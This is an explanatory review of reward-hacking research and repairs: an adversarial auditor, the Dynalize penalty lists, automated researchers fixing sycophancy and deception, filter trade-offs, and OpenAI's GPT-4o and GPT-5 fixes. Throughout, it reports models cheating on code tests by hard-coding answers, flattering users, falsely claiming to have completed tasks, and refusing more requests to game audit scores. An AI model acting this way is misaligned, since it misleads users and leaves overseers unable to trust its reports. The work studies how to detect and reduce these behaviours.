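Reward hacking can spread from one kind of task to another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how both the hacking and a remedy spread across sycophancy, length bias and cheating on code. They kept a reward model fixed and trained two other models against each other. The Hacker, a language model, is trained to produce answers that earn a high reward without being detected. The Auditor, a small classifier, uses the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine.

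The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the Hacker's high-reward answers are simply good. To choose among them, the team scores each answer by

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

where $G$ measures how far the answer's reward exceeds that of the answer people preferred. $C$ compares two directions in the reward model's activity: from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. It is 1 if the directions match. A high $S$ therefore means that the Hacker's answer earned its extra reward through something other than what distinguished the preferred answer.

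Once the Auditor is trained, a new policy learns from the reward

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=2$, an answer that the Auditor scores as 90 percent likely to be genuine keeps 81 percent of its reward, and one scored at 20 percent keeps 4 percent. This remedy changes the objective and is similar to the multiplying penalty Wu and Tang used.

A Hacker trained only on code raised the rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing rewarded it for agreeing with users. One trained only on sycophancy raised the rate of cheating on code from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. The table shows how well an Auditor trained on one flaw protected a policy from the others:

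| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| Sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Length | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Code | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |
| All three | 39.2 | 165 | 21.4 |

Protection carried over well between sycophancy and length, but much less well to or from code. The Auditor's detection accuracy followed the same pattern. When trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, the Auditor correctly ranked an exploit against a genuine answer about 76 percent of the time. Accuracy was 55 to 62 percent for transfer to or from code, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

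Some of the weaker results may not be transfer. Multiplying every reward by the same number below 1, without changing the KL term, has the same effect as strengthening the KL term. Even an Auditor that guessed could therefore keep the policy closer to its starting point, where all three flaws were less common. In the main experiments, a KL penalty without any Auditor brought Llama-2-7B to 57.6 percent sycophancy, a length of 271 tokens and 47.9 percent cheating on code. The cross-domain results involving code are close to these figures, while those for transfer between sycophancy and length are clearly better. The cross-domain comparison does not measure helpfulness, which the KL penalty lowered by almost 10 points.

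Khalifa and colleagues found that penalties for cheating in the number-puzzle experiments also reduced cheating on ordinary programming tests. Models that had learned to overwrite the puzzle's test cheated on the programming tests by writing programs that returned the expected answers to the visible test cases. A monitor that checked only for altered files would have missed this, so a test in a new domain has to count other forms of the same flaw.

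### Repairs found by automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether repairs carry over for ten flaws, including sycophancy, deception, social bias and reward hacking. They had AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for repairs to small open models. Five agents worked on each flaw for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

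The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model starts at 60 percent and reaches 70, it has closed a quarter of the gap to 100. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares and is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement.

For all ten flaws, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The hidden benchmark for sycophancy, for example, used false premises and repeated pushback over several turns. The team also applied one leading method for each flaw to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. In tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which another model generates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, the repaired models did better than the originals on almost every flaw.

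This transfer seems to depend on using several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues had agents work on only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0 percent on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9 percent on a third. Three more teams each worked on a single benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. All three improved results on their own benchmark, but their average change on the others was close to zero.

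Even with several benchmarks, a higher benchmark score did not always mean better transfer. The researchers ran Petri on four methods for reducing deception, from different points in the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and one near the top scored 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. The method near the bottom scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model, although it had improved scores on every benchmark in the search.

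Some of the best methods changed the data, and others changed the objective. For deception, the best method kept the ordinary fine-tuning loss and changed the examples. Each example planted a statement in a passage and asked the model to continue truthfully. The examples came in matched pairs, one with a false statement, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, and one with a true statement. The target answer corrected the false statement and continued from the true one, so the model could not succeed by contradicting everything. This method closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks used in the search.

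For sycophancy, changing the objective was more important. Chen and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen3.5-2B with limits on what the agents could change. The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed overall and on two of the three benchmarks:

| What the agents could change | Overall (%) | Feedback on users' work (%) | Reddit conflicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of public data, with the ordinary loss | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
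| Any data, with the ordinary loss | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| Any data, plus a KL term | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| Anything | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 |

Agents could use the KL term to keep answers to ordinary prompts unchanged, or to pull answers given under pressure towards those given without pressure. The winning method in the unrestricted search also adjusted the frozen reference model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, then trained the model to match the adjusted reference.

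Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data, at least in this case. The geometric mean makes the difference look larger than it was on some benchmarks. Changing the data alone achieved more than half of the unrestricted improvement on feedback but almost none of it on the Reddit conflicts, which kept the mean low. Irpan and colleagues, by contrast, found that consistency training reduced sycophancy about equally through the data and through the loss. Chen and colleagues ran each restricted search only once and did not try these methods on the hidden benchmark, so their comparison shows which changes raised the scores but doesn't test whether those changes carried over.

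Changing only the data worked much better on a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5, as the researcher, could create training examples but not new methods. With about 2,400 examples, it brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But its search for examples used the same kind of Petri audit that produced these scores, so the scores are weaker evidence of transfer than results on a hidden benchmark.

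Of the 1,601 proposed methods, 56 percent filtered their examples and 55 percent used matched pairs. To preserve other abilities, 63 percent added either a KL term, which changes the objective, or a sample of ordinary instructions, which changes the data. Most of this evidence is therefore about combinations of data and objective changes, and it cannot show which of the two made the repair carry over.

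### Different flaws and longer optimization

A policy that can no longer use one exploit may find another, especially if training continues for long enough. Baldo and colleagues, from the company Sword Health and the University of Lisbon, therefore let the list of penalties change during training. Their method, Dynalize, uses the reward

$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t}h_j(x,y)$$

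Here $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list of active penalties at step $t$. The indicator $h_j$ is 1 if the reply shows behaviour $j$ and 0 otherwise, and each behaviour shown lowers the reward by $\lambda=0.5$ points. If a reply scores 2.0 and shows three of the behaviours, its reward is 0.5, so a reply that scores 1.0 and shows none of them will beat it.

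The list changes as follows:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the answers that training is about to reinforce.
2. It describes any new habit precisely enough for a judge to recognize it in a single answer.
3. A second check discards the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
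4. A smaller language model checks every answer against the whole list.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the answers in a step triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In clinical counselling, the policy wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward model was trained on psychologists' preferences. The independent measure was MindEval, in which a judge rates whole conversations with simulated patients from 1 to 6. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and the independent measure was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which is scored from 0 to 100.

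| Task and training | Best checkpoint | Steps 150–200 | Step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Under longer optimization, the policy trained on the reward model alone declined in quality while its reward kept rising. Dynalize did much better and ended above that policy's best checkpoint on both tasks. Its scores also fell after their peak, by 0.12 points in counselling and 1.6 in writing. Some of that drop is expected, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance. The runs lasted only 200 steps, so they do not show whether the decline would continue.

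GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmarks. In counselling, the researchers had two other models rate the same conversations, and both put Dynalize ahead by at least as much as GLM 5.2 did. About half of the gain on MindEval came from one of its five criteria, which covers natural language and the absence of stock phrases. Clinical accuracy improved by only 0.19 points, so the penalties improved the style of the replies more than their clinical content.

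Without penalties, the habits spread. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also appeared in the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 percent.

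Dynalize can respond to a habit only after it has appeared. The "Okay" openings grew just as they had without penalties until a penalty covered them. Removing a penalty when the habit disappears can also let the habit return. In creative writing, Dynalize added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45.

The only comparison was with the reward model alone, so the experiment does not show that the list has to change during training. A useful control would start a new run with all 20 penalties from the counselling run in place. If the policy did equally well, the developer would need a good list but no proposer. If the policy found new exploits, that would support changing the list during training.

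Baldo and colleagues also used the penalties to test a repair to the training data. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the answers in the counselling run. In each pair, the preferred answer triggered no penalties and had a reward above the 75th percentile, while the other answer triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones and retrained the reward model.

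The new reward model failed in the same way. As training continued, the score it gave rose, while the policy's MindEval score improved and then declined. Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits as mostly different from the earlier ones. Some were clearly new, such as ending a conversation with a single word like "Night." That habit could be an over-correction, since many of the original penalties were for long-winded replies.

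But some exploits appear on both lists, such as asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words back and turning a question into a menu of options. The new pairs therefore failed to remove some of the habits they targeted and left room for others. One possible reason is that every preferred answer had to score well with the original reward model. An answer could do so through a habit not yet on the list, and the new pairs would then have taught the reward model to favour that habit.

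Accuracy on the reward model's test set barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 percent, so it gave no warning. Such a test set measures how well the model ranks answers already collected. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model scores too highly, and these may be rare or absent in the test set. To find out whether a retrained reward model is safe to optimize against, a developer has to train a policy on it.

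Beigi and colleagues got a better result by retraining the reward model with the Hacker's answers as new preference data, then training Llama-3.1-8B against it. Sycophancy fell from 67.6 to 43.1 percent and cheating on code from 56.9 to 32.3 percent. Using the Auditor to reduce rewards worked better, with rates of 36.4 and 18.4 percent, and preserved more helpfulness. These figures cover only the flaws the team set out to measure, so a new habit like the one-word replies in the counselling run would not show up in them.

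The Auditor's advantage more likely comes from learning over many rounds against a Hacker that was trying to avoid detection than from checking answers throughout training, which is the paper's explanation. The paper contrasts this checking with a retrained reward model, which it considers a one-time fix. But the Auditor does not change during this stage either, and a reward model also scores every answer. The result shows that a separate detector can make better use of the same exploits than a retrained reward model, but not that one-time repairs must fail.

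How long a test must run depends on the flaw. In Beigi and colleagues' unrepaired runs, cheating on code caused an early and sudden collapse in true performance. With length bias, true performance peaked early and then declined. With sycophancy, the reward and true performance improved together for a long time before they separated. A run long enough to expose cheating could therefore be too short to expose sycophancy.

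The search for a repair can exploit a flawed signal too. Chen and colleagues had agents reduce ten flaws in GLM-4-32B at once, using scores from Petri audits. A model could improve its scores by refusing more requests, so the team rejected any model that refused harmless requests more often than the original did. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0 on their combined measure but was rejected for this reason, and the best remaining model scored 21.6.

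### After another stage of training

Researchers have done less to test whether repairs survive later training. An early test can mislead. On the number puzzle, models fine-tuned on a few cheating examples hardly cheated until reinforcement learning began. Khalifa and colleagues saw the same delay in coding, where Qwen3-8B cheated in 3 percent of its passing answers to HumanEval problems after fine-tuning and in 17 percent after reinforcement learning on the puzzle. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning still worked on the puzzle itself after reinforcement learning.

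Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The late rise in Olmo 3's sycophancy during reinforcement learning suggests that they might not. A developer could test this directly by repairing sycophancy in a fine-tuned model, then giving the repaired and unrepaired models the same reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. If the two models ended up equally sycophantic, the developer would have to make the repair later or repeat it.

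Filtering can also fail when a developer generates answers under one prompt and trains on them under another. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote short programs for tasks in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially, which counted as a hack. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required a hack, and 28 percent of its answers contained one.

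The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and used a language model to select those without hacks. They removed two or three more hacks found by hand, which left only 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers but deleted the instruction to pass the tests from the prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more often than it had before training. When they left the instruction in the training prompt, training on the same answers made the model hack less.

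Deleting the instruction is the reverse of inoculation prompting, which adds one. The answers came from a model that had been told to care about the tests. Without that instruction in the prompt, the model had to become more concerned with tests to reproduce those answers.

The researchers think most of the effect came from the reasoning included in the answers. About half of the reasoning traces contained a mention of the tests, 32 percent contained a stated intention to pass them, and 20 percent contained a remark that one was wrong. The final program was always honest, but training also reinforced the reasoning that came before it.

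Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a similar model even when the text does not appear to express it. To check this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often before this training. But in all of these models, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini.

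The filter may also have changed which problems remained. If it mostly removed problems where models tended to hack, talking about the tests would be the closest a model could come to hacking the rest. Taking the best of ten answers made this less likely, because a problem stayed in the data if even one answer was honest. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test the researchers' explanation directly, but they had not done this when they published the result.

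The filter worked in the number-puzzle experiments, where one difference was that nobody had told o4-mini to cheat when it wrote the answers. A developer who filters data should therefore check the prompt that produced it and read the reasoning as well as the final answers. If the original prompt encouraged the flaw, generating new answers under the ordinary prompt is probably safer than filtering the old ones.

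## Counting what each repair throws away

A repair usually removes some useful training signal along with the flaw. For example, penalties for cheating can reduce a model's coding skill, and training against sycophancy can make it reject valid corrections. To compare repairs, a developer needs to know how much of the flaw remains, how much useful signal was lost and in which cases, and what resources each repair takes to run and to reverse.

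### What a filter removes

Suppose 5 percent of 100,000 training examples are flawed. A filter catches 90 percent of the flawed examples and wrongly flags 5 percent of the clean ones:

| | Flawed examples | Clean examples | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
| Removed | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| Left | 500 | 90,250 | 0.55% |

The filter cuts the flawed share to about a ninth of what it was, but more than half of the examples it removes are clean, because there are so many more clean examples than flawed ones. That fraction grows as the flaw gets rarer. If only 1 percent of the examples were flawed, the same filter would remove 900 flawed examples and 4,950 clean ones.

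The developer could raise the threshold for flagging an example. If the filter then caught 70 percent of the flawed examples and flagged 1 percent of the clean ones, it would remove only 950 clean examples but leave 1,500 flawed ones, or 1.6 percent of the remaining data. That may be too many, because in the number-puzzle experiments, a dataset with 1.2 percent cheating answers was enough to start several models cheating during reinforcement learning.

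Losing 4,750 clean examples at random would do little harm, but a filter makes most of its mistakes on clean examples that resemble flawed ones, such as correct answers to hard questions or harmless text on sensitive subjects. Suppose 10,000 of the clean examples are of this kind, and the filter wrongly flags 25 percent of them but only 2.6 percent of the rest. The total loss is still about 4,750, but it includes a quarter of the clean examples the model probably needs most.

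*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) measures what filtering removes when examples are hard to label. It applies Confident Learning, a method for finding probable label errors, to Russian texts labelled by emotion. The method flagged 1,841 examples, 58 percent of which belonged to two classes that are hard to tell apart, sarcasm and neutral. Removing the flagged examples lowered the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, from 0.935 to 0.932. On a smaller dataset where the classifier was much weaker, removing more than a third of the examples raised the score from 0.644 to 0.658. Filtering did not improve the score in any of the other experiments.

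*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audits how four filters that developers use to remove harmful text before pre-training handle sensitive subjects. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that the filters flagged. One filter had flagged a sentence about examining warts. The filter in the example above would have an equally high share of mistaken flags if only about 0.7 percent of its data were flawed. But the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5 percent figure may not hold for ordinary web text.

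The errors also fell unevenly across groups. The comparison covers only sentences that at least one filter flagged. Among these, a blocklist of sexual words flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures were 61.4 percent for women and 47.3 percent for men. A list of slurs showed the opposite pattern for gender identity, flagging 3.5 percent of the transgender mentions and 5.7 percent of the cisgender ones, so a developer has to audit the particular filter it uses.

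Removing more text does not guarantee removing more of the flaw. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) describes a quality classifier that removed 45 percent of sentences but kept 69.3 percent of the ones other filters had classed as harmful. Deleting the same share at random would have kept only 55 percent of the harmful ones on average.

A developer can reduce these losses by removing smaller pieces of data. As a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to biology. In post-training, the developer can often keep the prompt and replace only the flawed answer, so the hard and sensitive questions stay in the training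 data.

### What a regularizer removes

A regularizer deletes no examples, but it can remove part of what a score measures. Let $Q$ be an answer's quality and $L$ its length, both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.4. Quality then splits into two parts:

$$Q=0.4\,L+\sqrt{1-0.4^2}\;U$$

where $U$ also has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with length. Suppose a regularizer forces the score to be uncorrelated with length, as ODIN's does for its quality score. The score can then track quality only through $U$, so its correlation with quality is at most $\sqrt{0.84}$, or about 0.92.

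If quality $Q$ and length $L$ are jointly Gaussian, a score equal to $U$ ranks about 87 percent of random pairs correctly. Because $U$ is proportional to $Q-0.4L$, all of its errors rank a longer, better answer below a shorter, worse one.

Ideal ties instead reduce only the direct effect of length. Write the score as $aQ+bL$, where $b$ is that effect. The score's covariance with length is $0.4a+b$, so zero correlation requires $b=-0.4a$, which means subtracting points for length. Ideal ties penalize only $b$, so enough of them push it towards zero and leave $a$ unchanged. The score then depends only on quality, but it still has a correlation of 0.4 with length because better answers are longer on average.

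Even ideal ties can lower accuracy if the model judges quality imperfectly, because the spurious feature may have been helping it guess. In the emoji experiment by Moya and colleagues, where safe answers usually had more emojis, training with 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on similar data from 96.1 to 92.6 percent. In the hotel experiment, accuracy on similar data did not fall.

If the answers in a supposed tie differ slightly in quality, the random labels also teach the model to ignore some of that difference. Moya and colleagues analysed this case. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and $\tau^2$ the average squared difference in quality within ties, relative to ordinary pairs. If quality and length are uncorrelated, the weight on quality shrinks by the factor

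$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\tau^2}$$

With 30 percent ties and $\tau^2=0.1$, the model's weight on quality falls by about 4 percent. In the earlier example, the same share of ties with a strong contrast in length cut the weight on length from 0.8 to 0.25, so the trade is still worthwhile. But if the supposed ties differ in quality as much as ordinary pairs do, the weight on quality falls by 30 percent.

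Ties do more damage if the longer answer is consistently better. Suppose that in every pair treated as a tie, each extra unit of length comes with 0.4 extra units of quality. The margin is then zero when $b=-0.4a$, so these ties push the model towards the same length penalty as the regularizer. A developer who makes ties by shortening answers therefore has to check that the cuts remove only padding.

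The theory also doesn't cover RRM's ties, which pair two answers taken from other prompts. Moya and colleagues point out that such answers generally differ in content, so training on them affects the weights on quality as well.

### When length is part of quality

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that suppressing length on every question makes reward models less accurate. People may want a long answer when they ask for a simple explanation, but a short one when they ask what makes garlic spicy.

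Their remedy, adaptive length bias mitigation, starts from ODIN's separate scores for quality and length. A third output reads the prompt $x$ and predicts how much length should count:

$$r(x,y)=r_Q(x,y)+w(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

Bu and colleagues compared this method with ODIN and with length-balanced training data, using Vicuna-7B and the WebGPT human comparisons. They divided the pairs into "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive". For the last column, GPT-4o judged each policy against the one trained on the unrepaired reward model.

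| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Errors, length-neutral (%) | Errors, length-sensitive (%) | Policy's average length | Policy's wins and losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 62.2 | 64.2 | 19.5 | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | 37.2 | 44.3 | 125 | 25 and 45 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | 39.1 | 45.1 | 206 | 28 and 31 |
| Adaptive | 63.2 | 46.6 | 30.5 | 228 | 37 and 28 |

Changing the data and changing the objective both over-corrected, and they reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Balancing the data makes winners and losers equally long on average, but the weight on length can still be nonzero. Only the subtracted term remains in the DPO formula for that weight, so the weight becomes negative if longer winners tend to win by more. This may be why the policy trained with balanced data wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning.

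The adaptive method's results are harder to interpret because Bu and colleagues divided the pairs by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers rather than by what each question called for. Some of the "length-sensitive" pairs may therefore reflect the raters' bias towards long answers. The weight $w(x)$ comes from the same raters, so it could be largest on the questions where they were most biased. A fairer test would be to ask people whether the extra material in the longer answer was useful.

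Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead change the data to teach a reward model when length matters (*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*). They keep the answer fixed and change the prompt. A preferred answer of 200 words should score higher under the original prompt than when the prompt adds a 150-word limit. A rejected answer of 100 words should score higher with the limit than without it. Because both sides of each comparison use the same answer, length alone cannot determine the label, and the model has to relate the length to the request.

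Simply adding length instructions to ordinary preference pairs worked less well. It taught reward models to follow the instructions but made them worse at judging quality.

### Running costs and reversing a repair

A developer pays once to filter data or write matched pairs and can reuse the result in many training runs, but pays for a monitor in every run. If a policy writes 256 answers at each of 200 steps, a language model has to judge 51,200 answers, and must repeat this whenever the developer restarts training. A probe costs much less because it uses activations the policy has already computed.

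Much of the work in using a regularizer or a penalty is choosing its weight. Trying five weights with three random seeds each takes 15 runs. Cai and colleagues note that length penalties are sensitive to other training settings and to the base model, so the developer may have to repeat the search for a new model. More flexible regularizers add more choices. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) sorts answers into bins by length and penalizes differences between the distributions of scores in each pair of bins. Ten bins require 45 comparisons, and the developer has to choose the number of bins as well as the weight.

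Ties need no new term in the loss, but the developer still has to decide how many to use. Selecting 500 ties by margin from a pool of 2,000 takes about three quarters as much computation as training on the whole pool, because every tie has to be scored and scoring a tie takes about half as much computation as training on it. The full pool also worked better in the hotel experiment, with 95.3 percent accuracy under reversed correlations compared with 92.1 percent for the selected ties. Selection is more useful when people have to check each tie.

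Repairing a finished model takes less computation than retraining, but it may not work as well. When Moya and colleagues continued training the flawed hotel model on the ordinary pairs and all 2,000 ties, its accuracy under reversed correlations was 80.2 percent, compared with 95.3 percent when they started again from the original model. With only 100 ties, continuing gave the better result, 67.3 percent versus 55.9 percent.

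| Remedy | Main cost | What a developer can inspect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Checking each example once | The removed examples | Restore them and retrain |
| Matched pairs and ties | Writing and checking answers once | Each pair and its label | Remove the pairs and retrain |
| Regularizer | Repeated runs to choose its weight | Changes in the scores | Remove the term and retrain |
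| Monitor with screening or a penalty | Judging answers throughout every run | The flagged answers, if the developer saves them | Retrain from an earlier checkpoint |
| Separate length score | Training an extra output | The length score of each answer | Add the length score back |

Repairs to the data are easier to inspect because a person can read the removed examples or the new pairs and find specific mistakes. A regularizer produces no list of examples to read, so the developer can only train models with and without it and look for answers whose scores changed.

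A separate correction is the easiest to undo. *CoLD* (2025) applies one to models that score each step of a mathematical solution. It estimates the length bias during training and subtracts it from the scores when the model is used, so a developer who finds the correction too strong could reduce it without retraining the scorer. But a policy already trained on the corrected scores would have to be trained again to reverse their effect.

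## What AI companies have done

When a company finds a flaw in a model that people already use, it usually has to act before it can retrain the model. It can bring back the previous model or add an instruction to the system prompt, the text a company or developer puts before a conversation. These steps don't change the training data or the objective, so the next model can learn the same flaw unless the company also repairs the training. OpenAI has described going through this sequence twice, first with sycophancy and then with a habit of mentioning goblins.

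### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, feed their anger and doubts, and urge them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what happened a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy back.

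The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, but hypothetical numbers can illustrate its account of how the changes caused a problem together. Suppose the original signals score an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, and three changes each shift the difference by 0.4 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the correction 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so training starts to reinforce flattery.

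OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. None of them tested for sycophancy, and the automated tests it did run had good results. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly relied on the kind of rating that the new reward had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would do well on both the reward and the trial. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

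By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the new version of GPT-4o was sycophantic. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, change its training and system prompts, and offer a choice of default personalities.

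OpenAI does not say in either statement what it did with the thumbs ratings. It could have lowered their weight, which would change the objective, or removed ratings that rewarded flattery, which would change the data. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

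### A sycophancy score in GPT-5's reward

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed the training itself to reduce sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing document published with the model, says that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than post-training does. OpenAI took conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal.

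This remedy changes the objective and is similar in form to the probe penalty that Papadatos and Freedman tested. On a fixed set of conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. The GPT-4o in this comparison came after the rollback, so the rollback had removed the April increase but a good deal of sycophancy remained.

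Two kinds of measurement both show an improvement, so it is probably real. It is less certain how much of it came from the new reward, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and OpenAI reports no version of GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy score. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the same scorer produced the reward and the test results. If it did, any scorer mistakes that GPT-5 learned to exploit would count as improvements. Alongside these results, OpenAI gives no figure for how readily GPT-5 accepts valid corrections, a test that many of the sycophancy fixes in research failed.

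### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

A second repair to GPT-5 changed both the data and the reward. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have done things it had not. OpenAI explains that models can learn this during reinforcement learning because an answer that tricks a fallible grader earns a high reward.

The company built tasks that the model could not fully complete. Some were coding tasks that required network access the model didn't have. In others, the search tool returned errors, or the user asked about an image that was missing. The company rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task.

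The two changes depend on each other. If OpenAI had added impossible tasks but kept a reward for apparent success, the only way to earn that reward would have been to fool the grader. If it had added the reward for honesty but kept only solvable tasks, the model would have had few chances to earn it. The table compares the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers on coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
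| Deceptive answers when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Recall on AbstentionBench (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The tests in the top three rows closely resemble the training tasks. The gain is much smaller on AbstentionBench, which covers a broader range of questions that a model should decline to answer. The measures differ, so the gains are not directly comparable, but the pattern suggests that OpenAI's repair worked best on tasks similar to those used in training.

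### The reward that favoured goblins

ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training for this personality led its models to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the model's launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase did not seem alarming, but the words became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then noticed that they were concentrated in the Nerdy personality. That personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about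 78 times that of all other responses.

OpenAI then looked for a reward that could explain it. Using Codex, its coding agent, it compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs from the same task that did not. Shapira and colleagues used the same kind of same-prompt comparison to study sycophancy. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. That figure is a share of datasets, so it does not show how much higher the scores were.

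OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. In an invented example, the rate with the prompt might rise from 1 in 100 responses to 5 in 100, while the rate without it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. The second increase would be easy to miss in a test with a few hundred prompts.

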